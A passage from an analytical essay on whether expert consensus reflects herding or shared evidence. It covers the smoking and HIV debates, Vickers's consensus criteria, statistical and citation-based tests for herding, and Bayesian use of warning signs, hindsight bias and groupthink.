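Nobody could suggest such a trait. Genes also could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* credits this trend with defeating Fisher's hypothesis. Fisher had answered that the trend might have a separate cause, and that lung cancer was rising faster in men although women's smoking had increased more. But most of those women had started smoking later than men. If cigarettes cause cancer after a long delay, women's death rates should eventually have risen too, and in 1987 lung cancer overtook breast cancer as the leading cancer killer of American women. In 1996 researchers published the most needed test of Fisher's theory, a comparison of identical twins in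 which only one smoked, and found more lung cancer among the smokers.

Fisher was partly right about genes. In 2008 geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but each copy raises the risk of cancer by only about 30%. By Cornfield's reasoning, a factor that weak cannot explain a ninefold difference.

In this case, the financial incentives favoured dissent. Fisher, himself a smoker, was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry. Paul Stolley, quoted in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), observed that Fisher never organised a study to follow up his theory. The winning side also copied something, but it was a rule of method, and the evidence on smoking kept growing. Cornfield and colleagues had recommended ratios such as "nine times" for judging causes and absolute numbers for judging the size of a health problem.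 Poole, in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, complains that epidemiologists have handed down this rule "without citation or critical reflection" ever since.

### HIV and AIDS

Duesberg was a distinguished virologist who had helped discover the first known cancer gene. In 1987 he argued in the journal Cancer Research that HIV was harmless, because it seemed to infect very few of the immune cells that AIDS patients lose and because patients fell ill years after their bodies had made antibodies against it. He later blamed AIDS in rich countries on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug doctors prescribed for HIV.

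Some facts supported Duesberg's charge of conformity. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, told a press conference that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, before the American papers on it had been published. AIDS research money then went overwhelmingly to studies of HIV. Duesberg lost a large federal grant and said reviewers had punished him for his views.

People with haemophilia had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products, but Duesberg blamed their illness on the products themselves. Sarah Darby and colleagues at Oxford tested this with records of haemophilia patients throughout Britain. Before 1985, about 8 in every 1,000 men with severe haemophilia died each year. By 1991–92 the rate had reached 81 among those with HIV, but it stayed at 8 among those without HIV, who also used clotting products. A study of 715 gay men in Vancouver tested his claim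 that recreational drugs caused AIDS. AIDS developed in 136 of the 365 men with HIV and in none of the 350 without it, although many of the men without HIV also used the drugs.

The treatment trials were a harder test of the claim that HIV causes AIDS. Chemists had designed a new class of drugs to block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce. If the virus was harmless, blocking it should not have helped anyone. In a trial published in 1997, Scott Hammer and colleagues gave 1,156 American patients two older drugs and added one of the new ones for half of them. Of the patients on three drugs, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two.

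Duesberg was right that doctors had expected too much of AZT. The first trial ended early in 1986, after 19 patients on a placebo and only one on AZT had died. But in the much longer Concorde trial, with 1,749 participants, healthy people with HIV who started AZT at once lived no longer than those who waited. Duesberg also identified a real puzzle about how the virus did its damage. In 1995 two teams showed that the body makes and destroys vast numbers of viruses and immune cells every day during the apparently quiet years.

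South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took the dissenters seriously and invited Duesberg onto an advisory panel in 2000. His government delayed providing drugs that treat HIV and drugs that stop mothers from passing it to their babies. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people South Africa treated with the number it could feasibly have reached. They estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005 and left 35,000 babies with HIV. Nicoli Nattrass, an economist in Cape Town, compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that moved faster, and estimated 343,000 avoidable deaths between 1999 and 2007. Both figures depend on assumptions about how quickly clinics could have expanded, but even if the true number of deaths were half as large, mistaking a sound consensus for herding would have done enormous harm.

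### What these cases had that the failures lacked

Experts in all three fields had several kinds of evidence that were unlikely to share the same errors. Cancer researchers had interviews with patients, studies that followed healthy people for years, death records and animal experiments. As Zwahlen notes, each independent source multiplies the odds in favour of a claim, whereas the hundred reports on Iraq's mobile laboratories all depended on one man.

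The experts also made predictions that could easily have failed. Temperatures rose as scientists had forecast, and patients lived longer on drugs aimed at HIV. By contrast, UN inspectors could not find the weapons the agencies expected, and the corn oil in the Minnesota experiment lowered cholesterol without preventing heart attacks.

Outside checks were most thorough in the climate case, where a sceptic rebuilt the temperature record with money from other sceptics. In the smoking case, Fisher obtained the original counts on inhaling, but only after some years. Before 2008, by contrast, the United States refused the IMF's requests for a full assessment of its financial system.

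### Vickers's criteria for "future-proof" science

Most people cannot judge climate models or drug trials for themselves. On the day of Tierney's column, the economist John Kay argued in the Financial Times that science is a matter of evidence, not of what most scientists think. The philosopher Peter Vickers gives outsiders nearly the opposite advice. According to Durham University, where he teaches, he thinks they should leave the scientific evidence alone and look only at the scientists. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that a claim will last if it meets two conditions:

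- the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse
- at least 95% of that community would describe the claim as a "scientific fact"

He contends that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned, although scientists have had every opportunity to do so.

The failures covered so far do not refute him. The Iraq estimate came from one country's agencies, three of which recorded dissents. In Norum's survey, 92% of respondents supported dietary advice, which falls short of 95%. Nearly all of them accepted the vaguer claim that diet has some connection with heart disease, and that claim has survived. But the criteria pass these tests partly because the necessary surveys do not exist. Nobody asked economists in 2006 whether it was a scientific fact that the banks were sound, or asked AI researchers in 1975 about neural networks.

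The lack of surveys also weakens the claim about history. Suppose each claim meeting the standard has a 5% chance of eventually being overturned. Twenty such claims would all survive 36% of the time, so a perfect record is weak evidence unless it covers many claims. Large, international scientific communities are also fairly recent, and some of the claims they accept have had only a few decades to fail.

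A deeper objection is that 95% agreement doesn't show how people came to agree. In an information cascade, everyone can end up agreeing on the wrong answer. Vickers relies on diversity to prevent this, since scientists from rival countries and schools have reasons to expose one another's mistakes. But scientists from fifty countries may all depend on one data set, and an outsider can discover that only by checking where the evidence came from, which Vickers advises against.

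He distrusts the alternative because he thinks it is seldom clear whether a prediction was really new and risky, as *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* reports. The same paper argues that a successful prediction shows only that a theory is at least partly true. The climate projections of the early 1970s are a good example, because they contained two errors that cancelled out.

Survey results also depend on who is asked and how. In 2021 Krista Myers and colleagues asked 2,780 Earth scientists about global warming. About 91% said that humans were the main cause, but among 153 confirmed climate experts the figure was nearly 99%. The claim therefore passes Vickers's test only among the climate experts. Wording can matter as much. Coda Story reports that in a pilot for the institute Vickers wants to set up to measure scientific consensus, a question about the colour of grass started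 an argument over whether colours exist outside the mind, and the answers were nearly worthless. Vickers concluded that he needed plainer questions.

Failing the test also doesn't show that a claim is doubtful. In 1959 a doctor could not have learned from any survey whether 95% of the world's scientists regarded the harm from cigarettes as a fact. Berkson was still disputing it after the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diagnosis* (2022). But the doctor could have read Cornfield's calculation and told her patients to stop smoking.

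## Tests that separate herding from a shared response to the same evidence

More surveys of the kind Vickers wants would not show whether experts had copied one another. People in a group may behave alike because they influence one another or because they are similar people in similar circumstances, and an observer cannot tell which from their behaviour alone. The economist Manski (2006) calls this the reflection problem in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, comparing it to watching a person and a mirror image move together. An observer who knew nothing of optics could not tell by watching whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or some outside force moves both.

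Manski set out the mathematics in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991). A simple version applies to experts. Suppose everyone in a field sees the same evidence, of strength z, and forms a view by this rule:

confidence = β × (average confidence in the field) + γ × z

Here β measures how far experts follow one another, and γ how far they respond to the evidence. All the experts are in the same position, so each one's confidence equals the average, which works out as

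average confidence = γz / (1 − β)

If each extra unit of evidence raises experts' confidence by ten points, it could be that nobody copies (β = 0) and the direct effect of evidence, γ, is 10. But the rise would be the same if β were 0.5 and γ were 5, or if β were 0.9 and γ were 1. All three combinations give the same confidence for every amount of evidence, so no amount of opinion data can show whether experts judged the evidence independently or copied one another.

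A critic can distinguish herding from a shared response to evidence by comparing experts who had the same evidence but different colleagues, or vice versa. If no such experts can be found, the critic can look for a pattern that shared evidence could not produce. Some of these tests need only published numbers, while others need a whole literature, a sudden event or a laboratory.

### Comparing experts' errors with their disagreements

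The simplest test compares how far experts were from the truth with how far they were from one another. Suppose 50 economists forecast growth of 2.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and the economy then shrinks by 1.5%. The average forecast missed by 4 points, or 20 times the standard deviation. The economists' close agreement was therefore a very poor sign of how much they knew.

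Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, applied this test to stock analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1987 to 2004. The forecast error was about 10 times the spread between analysts for large American companies, about 7 times for companies in the euro area and about 40 times for the full American sample. Forecasts made a year ahead were no more accurate than assuming that earnings would not change. Guedj and Bouchaud argue that if analysts had interpreted such poor information independently, the spread would have been about as large as the error, and they conclude that only copying can explain the gap.

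That conclusion is too strong. If n analysts make errors of similar size, and ρ is the correlation between any two analysts' errors, then roughly

(error of the average forecast / spread)² = [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / [n(1 − ρ)]

The large American companies had about 16 analysts each, so a ratio of 10 implies a correlation of about 0.99 between the analysts' errors. By the formula for the effective number of independent opinions, the 16 forecasts were worth barely more than one. But, as with the agencies that believed Curveball, the correlation does not show why the errors were alike. If a hundred people who know the odds predict the total of two dice, they will all say seven. Their predictions will typically miss by 2.4 but will not differ from each other, so the ratio is infinite even though nobody copied anybody.

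The economists in the example may have been in the same position as the dice players. If a pandemic nobody could foresee caused the recession, it would have thrown off all their forecasts equally, even if they had worked independently. Collecting more years of forecasts helps less than one might expect, because the dice players would keep agreeing and being wrong no matter how many rounds they played.

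Repeated misses in one direction are more informative. Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts were too optimistic on average, by about 60% a year before the results and 10% a month before. Herding is only one possible reason, since many analysts work for firms that profit from rising share prices. Disagreement between analysts carried some information, because they tended to make larger errors about companies on which they disagreed more (a correlation of 0.46).

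### Checking whether forecasters shade their views

A better test is based on whether the outcome falls above or below each forecast. Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati developed it in *Who Herds?* (2006), also for analysts' earnings forecasts.

Suppose the forecasts published so far average 2.5, and an analyst privately thinks 3.0 is the most likely figure. If she publishes 3.0, the outcome should be above her forecast about half the time. If she publishes 2.8 to stay closer to her colleagues, and her private estimate has a typical error of 0.5, the outcome will be above her forecast about 66% of the time. If an analyst privately expects a figure below the average and raises her forecast towards it, the outcome will be below her forecast more often than not.

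The test measures what share of the forecasts above the average turned out too high, and what share of those below it turned out too low. If the forecasts are honest, the mean of the two shares is 50%. Shading forecasts towards the average lowers that mean, and exaggerating their distance from the average raises it. An unexpected recession hardly affects the result. If 90% of the forecasts on each side prove too high, the shares are 90% and 10%, and their mean is still 50%.

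Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts who differed from the consensus overstated the difference, perhaps to get noticed. Guedj and Bouchaud had found signs of strong herding in the same kind of forecast, so an analyst can apparently exaggerate her disagreement with her colleagues and still make a forecast much closer to theirs than to the actual result. This is a good reason not to treat a high ratio of forecast error to the spread among forecasts as proof of copying.

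The shading test cannot detect an information cascade. An analyst who sincerely changes her mind after reading her colleagues' forecasts still publishes her best estimate, and the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of it. The test can detect people saying something other than what they believe, as in reputational herding, but it requires hundreds of dated forecasts with known outcomes. Nobody could have applied it to a single judgment such as whether Iraq had germ weapons.

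### Agreement that is too close

Another test compares the spread of physicists' measurements with their published margins of error. If the errors are independent, the results should differ from one another by roughly the stated margins. A fault common to everyone's equipment would move all the results in the same direction but would not bring them closer together. If the results are much closer together than the margins imply, either the margins were too wide or the physicists were steering towards the same number.

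Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes how this happened with the speed of light:

| Year | Investigators | Speed of light (km per second) | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 |

If the margins are standard errors, four independent results would agree as closely as the first four only about one time in a hundred. Two of them came from the same physicist, which makes the agreement a little less surprising. But Raymond Birge, who compiled the recommended values of the constants, later examined eight results from six investigators using four methods, and these agreed about twice as closely as their margins implied. All eight were wrong in the same direction, and the value Birge recommended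 in 1942 is about four margins away from the modern one.

Birge thought this happened because a new apparatus gives poor results at first, so the investigator looks for faults and corrects them until the answer is close to the accepted value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. He had encouraged the error himself by setting aside the more scattered readings as bad when he calculated the margin of 6 for the 1935 result. With all the readings included, the margin would have been about 13, and the modern value would not have looked surprising.

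Engineers helped expose the mistake. During the Second World War, the British used radar to guide bombers, and the distances were more accurate when calculated with a higher speed of light than the official one. In 1949 Carl Aslakson found the same discrepancy while using an American radar system for map-making, and he calculated a speed very close to today's.

Unlike comparing error with spread, this test does not require knowing the right answer, so a sceptic could have run it in 1941. Its weakness is that careful experimenters may state margins that are too wide. That seems unlikely to be the usual explanation in physics, where margins tend to be too narrow. The blog Overcoming Bias summarises a 1986 study by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff of ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside the range, and in seven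 other sets of measurements the share was between 7% and 57%.

The speed of light is also an unusually bad case. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, describes most of its historical charts as "a dull progression toward greater precision". *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes this description and disagrees that the progress was dull, but independent work would ideally produce a steady approach to the right value.

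Physicists have since found a way to prevent the problem. When a team at Fermilab measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, an outsider secretly altered the rate of the experiment's clock. Six groups then analysed the data, each with a further hidden shift. No group could tell whether its result matched the expected value until the shifts were removed at the end, so none could treat a match as a reason to stop making corrections.

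Opinion polls allow the same check, since their results should differ by chance alone. In a tied race, the lead in a poll of 900 people has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so only about 55% of such polls should show a lead of less than 2.5 points. Shortly before the 2024 American presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver found that 193 of 249 recent polls from the seven closest states, or 78%, showed a lead that small. He put the odds against this happening by chance at trillions to one and accused pollsters of herding.

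Silver's calculation assumes that pollsters report roughly a simple random sample, but many also adjust their samples so that the right share of respondents voted for each party last time. Since most people stick with their party, this makes polls less variable. To explain Silver's count, this adjustment would have to cut the standard error from 3.3 points to about 2, which is feasible. Pollsters who adopted it could therefore have produced similar results without looking at one another's numbers. The close polls were also not far wrong, since Donald Trump won all seven states but four of them by less than 2.5 points. A critic would need to know each pollster's method, and whether any pollster had withheld polls or changed the adjustment after seeing the result.

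### Following a claim through the literature

Most expert claims are not numerical, but experts usually cite sources for them. If the experts are all responding to the same evidence, they should cite the studies that count against a claim as well as those that support it.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, tested this on one claim about a muscle disease, inclusion body myositis. Many specialists believed that beta amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and traced the 675 citations behind their statements. Ten of the papers contained the main experimental evidence:

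| | Supportive papers | Critical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the 214 citations to these papers | 94% | 6% |

All four supportive papers came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Three of the critical papers came from independent laboratories, which had found no affected fibres in 28 of 35 patients. Nobody had refuted these results, but other researchers left them out. Two other critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so dislike of a rival group can't explain the neglect.

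Later papers also misreported the studies they cited. One study had found no amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Researchers first proposed that amyloid appears before other damage as a hypothesis, but later papers stated it as fact and cited the papers that had only proposed it. Of 37 citations for this point, nine were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

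Review articles did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted 220,553 supportive chains of citation from one paper to another, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group. The total overstates the support, because chains multiply whenever a paper cites several others. The concentration matters more, since a reader who relied on those reviews would probably never have heard of the critical results. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications that discussed the claim and found biased or invented support in eight.

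He suggests the belief may have been an information cascade. His evidence fits that well, because many researchers had apparently seen only their colleagues' verdicts and the favourable data. But he tested how the belief spread, not whether it was true. He also had to judge which papers were critical, though a colleague checked his reading of 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data. And he did not trace a sound claim for comparison, which would show some of the same habits because researchers often cite a review for a well-established fact. Leng's study of reviews about dietary fat partly guarded against this problem by comparing supportive reviewers with neutral and sceptical ones.

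*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation study of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In 51 follow-up studies, surgeons cited one another heavily but only twice cited a paper that questioned whether the operation was effective. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces thousands of citations for two popular claims about irrigation's water use and its share of food production. It counts the citation chains that end in a document that gives no source for the claim or doesn't make the claim at all. Someone who knows nothing about irrigation can do this.

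Citation tracing works on one claim at a time. In *Microparadigms*, Rzhetsky, Iossifov and colleagues (2006) used software to collect a very large number of published statements about how molecules interact, and measured how far earlier statements influenced later ones. They found that researchers tended to interpret new experiments in line with earlier published statements, whether or not those statements were true. Their calculations also ran into a version of the reflection problem, in which the same literature was consistent with either fewer than 5% or more than 90% of results being false, and anything in between was very unlikely. Ganguli reports in *Microparadigms in cell biology?* that an outside researcher wanted a future model to include more details of each experiment, such as the type of cell.

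Readers need outside evidence to tell which of those two literatures they are reading. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared 51,292 published claims that a drug makes a particular gene more or less active with a huge set of automated experiments. These experiments had tested the drugs systematically, regardless of what anyone had published. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

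Danchev and colleagues first compared how often papers on the same claim agreed, depending on whether they shared an author. Pairs with a shared author agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs without one. The gap could mean that scientists avoid contradicting themselves, or that the same team tends to use the same materials and get the same result.

They then examined 2,493 claims that several papers supported and that gave consistent results in the automated experiments. Claims were more likely to replicate if separate teams had studied them by different methods, and less likely if they came from a centralised community, where a few scientists had written most of the papers. The odds of replication in the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those in the least centralised. If 80% of claims replicated in the least centralised communities, for example, about 59% would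 replicate in the most centralised. A claim with many supporting papers from a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim with only one.

This is good evidence that ten papers from one circle of collaborators support a claim less strongly than ten from separate teams. It does not prove that close collaboration causes errors, because strong, obvious effects may attract many separate teams while only specialists study the doubtful ones. The evidence also covers only one type of biological claim, and the average cannot show that a particular consensus was a product of herding.

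### What happens to a field after its leader dies

Sometimes an event changes which colleagues experts associate with but not the evidence available to them. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) used as such events the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth prevails because its opponents eventually die. The scientists' median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

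For each leading scientist who had died, Azoulay and colleagues identified the small subfields in which the scientist had recently worked, using papers' topics rather than citations. They then compared these subfields with similar ones whose leading scientist had survived. The two groups had followed the same trend before the death. Afterwards, the dead scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected, while other scientists published 8.6% more. Within five years, these other scientists had made up for the whole decline. Their papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

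The death of a star scientist brought new scientists into the field, which should not have happened if scientists chose their topics only by the evidence. The stars had evidently discouraged some outsiders, though Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that they had done so by controlling grants or journals. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough. Fewer outsiders arrived after the death when the star's close collaborators had influence over funding or publication.

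An outsider may have had a sensible reason to stay away, however, since a well-funded leader would probably have reached any new result first. The study also measured who published rather than who was right, and new ideas can enter a field whose old ideas were sound. To support a charge of herding, a critic would also have to show that scientists became more willing to dispute a particular claim after the leader's death, even though no new evidence against it had appeared.

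### What people do in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid the reflection problem completely, because she knows what private evidence each person received. In Anderson and Holt's urn experiment, one urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. Each participant drew a ball in private and put it back before guessing in public.

Someone who draws a dark ball after two guesses for the light urn is in the same position as Carol in the cascade model. The odds still favour the light urn by 2 to 1, so she does best to ignore her own ball. Participants formed cascades in 41 of the 56 rounds where the earlier guesses gave them reason to. Because Anderson and Holt could see the draws, they knew these participants were following others against their own evidence.

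Later work suggests that people follow others less than they should. Georg Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments of this type. He used the results to identify the cases in which participants would have won more money by going against their own draw. In most of those cases, they stuck with it. The average participant gave up her own evidence only when the odds that it was misleading were above 2 to 1, although she would have won more money by doing so at anything above even odds.

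In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several reports, some of which repeated the same information. Suppose there are four equally good clues, 200, 100, 100 and 100. The best estimate is their average, 125. A participant sees the first clue directly and hears from three intermediaries, each of whom reports the average of the first clue and a different one of the others. She therefore receives 200, 150, 150 and 150. If she simply averages these numbers, she gets 162.5, because she has given the first clue 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made this mistake even though they knew how the reports had been produced, while others corrected for the repetition.

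The two findings are consistent with each other if people take the information in front of them at face value and think too little about what they have to infer. In the urn games, a participant sees her own ball but has to work out what earlier guesses imply about balls she never saw, and she gives her own ball too much weight. Participants in the double-counting experiment see the reports but have to work out that they overlap, and they count each report as if it were new.

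If experts behave like the participants in these experiments, those who handle the raw evidence should be fairly hard to sway, and those who receive only reports should be easily impressed by repetition. The dietary fat case fits this pattern, since the long list of panels impressed officials more than it did specialists such as Ahrens. But the participants were mostly students playing for small sums, with no careers to protect or colleagues to offend, so the experiments provide little evidence about reputational herding.

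### Which test suits which case

The shading test suits professions that publish numerical forecasts, such as economic forecasting. When results come with margins of error, as in physics or polling, a critic can check whether they agree too closely given those margins. Citation tracing works best for claims that spread through journals or official reports. For a belief held inside an organisation, a critic needs its internal records to find out who knew what.

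None of the five failures received a complete set of tests, and in some cases nobody seems to have run the most useful one.

| Episode | Tests already done | A useful test still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | Historians followed the main ideas back to their sources | A count of how many official reports relied on Coale and Hoover's simulation alone |
| Iraq's weapons | Inquiries traced the reports to their informants | A blind reading of the evidence by analysts who did not know the agencies' view |
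| Dietary fat | Leng traced citations of four trials | The same exercise for the population studies and the expert panels |
| Macroeconomics | Researchers compared public statements with private ones, and with bankers' own house purchases | Private opinions on the safety of banks, collected before economists saw the official assessments |
| Neural networks | Historians interviewed both camps | A citation trace showing when researchers began to cite Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks as a proof |

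Some of the missing tests are still possible. The papers that cite *Perceptrons* are still in libraries, and anyone with enough patience could sort them as Greenberg did. Other tests could only have been run at the time. In 2002 the CIA could have given engineers the dimensions of the aluminium tubes and asked what such tubes were for, without mentioning Iraq or centrifuges. In 2000 the organisers of NIPS could have sent reviewers the same paper under two titles, only one of which included "neural networks".

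An inexpensive test would have suited all five cases. An organiser asks experts for their opinions in private, shows half of them their colleagues' answers, and then asks everyone again. If the half who saw the answers move towards the majority and the others do not, the difference measures how far the experts follow one another. This gives a direct estimate of β, which no survey of final opinions can provide, though it does not show whether the experts were wise to follow their colleagues.

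## Which warning signs tell bad consensuses from good ones

Most outsiders can look for the seven warning signs in existing documents, though few can trace hundreds of citations or question experts in private.

### Seven signs in eight cases

The table covers the five mistaken consensuses and, as controls, the three that held up. "Present" means the record from before the verdict shows the sign, and "absent" means it suggests the opposite. "Disputed" means the evidence is mixed or comes mainly from what people said after the verdict.

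| Sign | Population | Iraq | Dietary fat | Macroeconomics | Neural networks | Climate | Smoking | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few independent sources | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Confidence without new evidence | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Disputed |
| Contrary evidence explained away | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Present |
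| Dissent penalised | Absent | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present |
| A shared model | Present | Disputed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Disputed | Absent |
| Misses not counted | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Endorsement rewarded | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Absent | Present |

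The cut-off is 1980 for population and dietary fat, March 2003 for Iraq, 2006 for macroeconomics, 2005 for neural networks, 1959 for smoking and 1996 for HIV. Climate has no cut-off because critics still make the charge, so hindsight could affect that column more than the others.

Several entries are close calls. The population column covers only the economic claim, because experts never agreed on the famine forecast, and the clearest examples of forgotten misses come from the popular authors. Nearly all AIDS researchers assumed that HIV was the cause, but that was the claim itself, not a model behind it. Iraq analysts also assumed that the weapons existed, but they shared a theory about how Saddam Hussein hid them, so that entry is disputed.

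One fact can also seem to show two signs. When inspectors found no weapons in Iraq, the CIA took this as proof that the weapons were well hidden. That could count as explaining away contrary evidence or as failing to count a miss, but in the table it counts only as the first. Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin followed a similar rule in a 1986 study of groupthink on a university's board of trustees, according to *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser's 1998 review of groupthink research. They also required at least two examples of each symptom, a standard that some entries here would fail.

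### From the table to a probability

A critic can turn the counts into a probability with Bayes' rule:

odds of error after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of mistaken consensuses with the sign / share of sound ones with it)

Suppose a reader starts by thinking that 10% of expert consensuses are wrong, which is odds of 1 to 9. Experts explained away contrary evidence in four of the five failures and two of the three control cases. This sign was therefore 1.2 times as common in the failures (0.8/0.67), so finding it raises the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 12%. A shared model was present in four of the five failures but only one of the three control cases. That makes it 2.4 times as common in the failures, so finding it alone raises the estimate from 10% to about 21%.

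The method fails for any sign that none of the control cases had, such as "few independent sources", because dividing by zero would make the critic certain that the experts were wrong. A standard correction adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the sign and one without. The next table applies this correction to every sign, first counting only the entries marked "present" and then also counting the disputed ones.

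| Sign | Failures with it | Control cases with it | Chance of error, starting from 10% | Same, with disputed entries counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few independent sources | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 28% | 32% |
| Confidence without new evidence | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 28% | 19% |
| A shared model | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 17% | 14% |
| Misses not counted | 1 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 14% | 28% |
| Contrary evidence explained away | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 12% | 11% |
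| Endorsement rewarded | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 11% | 14% |
| Dissent penalised | 1 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 7% | 12% |

These numbers only illustrate the method. All eight cases are famous and were chosen because their outcomes were already known. Even in a random sample, three control cases would be far too few, because a sign that occurs in half of all sound consensuses would be missing from all three one time in eight.

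Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several signs often overstates the evidence, because the signs often have a common cause. For example, economists who shared models without banks had less reason to worry about risky mortgages, so the shared models also helped them explain away contrary evidence. Suppose a critic puts the chance that a consensus is bad at 10%, then finds three signs, each with a ratio of 2.4. If the signs occur independently, her estimate should rise to 61%. If they always occur together, the second and third add no information, and her estimate should rise only to 21%.

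The starting figure of 10% is also a guess. Medicine has the closest thing to a measured rate. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of original articles in the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 that tested a practice doctors already used. In 146 of them (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 confirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

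The 40% figure can't be applied to all medical practice, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt and editors at leading journals prefer surprising results. If trials had tested only 5% of all practices, and 40% of those failed, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, depending on the untested ones. Many doctors also use treatments they don't consider proven, so a reversed practice is not always a mistaken consensus.

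The choice of starting figure matters more than most of the signs. A sign with a ratio of 2.4 raises a starting figure of 2% to about 5%, but raises a starting figure of 40% to 62%, so two people who accept every entry in the table can still disagree about whether to trust the experts.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

Using only documents from before the verdict does not remove hindsight, because their readers still know the outcome. In experiments described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some students read accounts that left out the outcome, while others read that a particular one had occurred, usually falsely.

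Students who did not know the outcome of the war gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Reporting an outcome made it seem more likely in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also disagreed about which facts had mattered. One fact in the account was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one group, students who believed that the British had won rated its importance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who did not know who had won. Similarly, an investigator who knows that Iraq had no weapons will probably find the German warning about Curveball more striking than a CIA officer did in 2002.

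Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and the average gap was still 9.2 points. Others had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered, which is close to the task of an official inquiry. Their guesses were off by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, a 2021 study of 890 people, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12.

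The bias may therefore be small in this experiment, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found it in many others, and in practical work such as medical diagnosis and court judgments. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier views might reduce it. A better version of the table would therefore need readers who did not know the verdicts. An organiser could disguise the disputes over the aluminium tubes and over inhaling cigarette smoke, then ask engineers and doctors from another country which group of experts looked more stubborn.

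### Whether groupthink symptoms predict failure

Psychologists have studied two of the seven signs, explaining away warnings and pressuring dissenters, as symptoms of groupthink. Esser considers a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues the most rigorous work on historical cases. Tetlock's team used historians' accounts of ten government decisions to compare each group of advisers with descriptions of textbook groupthink and of careful, "vigilant" decision-making.

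Tetlock and colleagues found that Janis's five classic fiascos resembled groupthink and his two successes resembled vigilance, as he had said. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which tried to appease Nazi Germany, also resembled groupthink. But the advisers behind the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not, so a group can avoid groupthink and still fail. Faults in how a group was organised predicted groupthink, but its cohesion, which Janis considered the main cause, hardly did.

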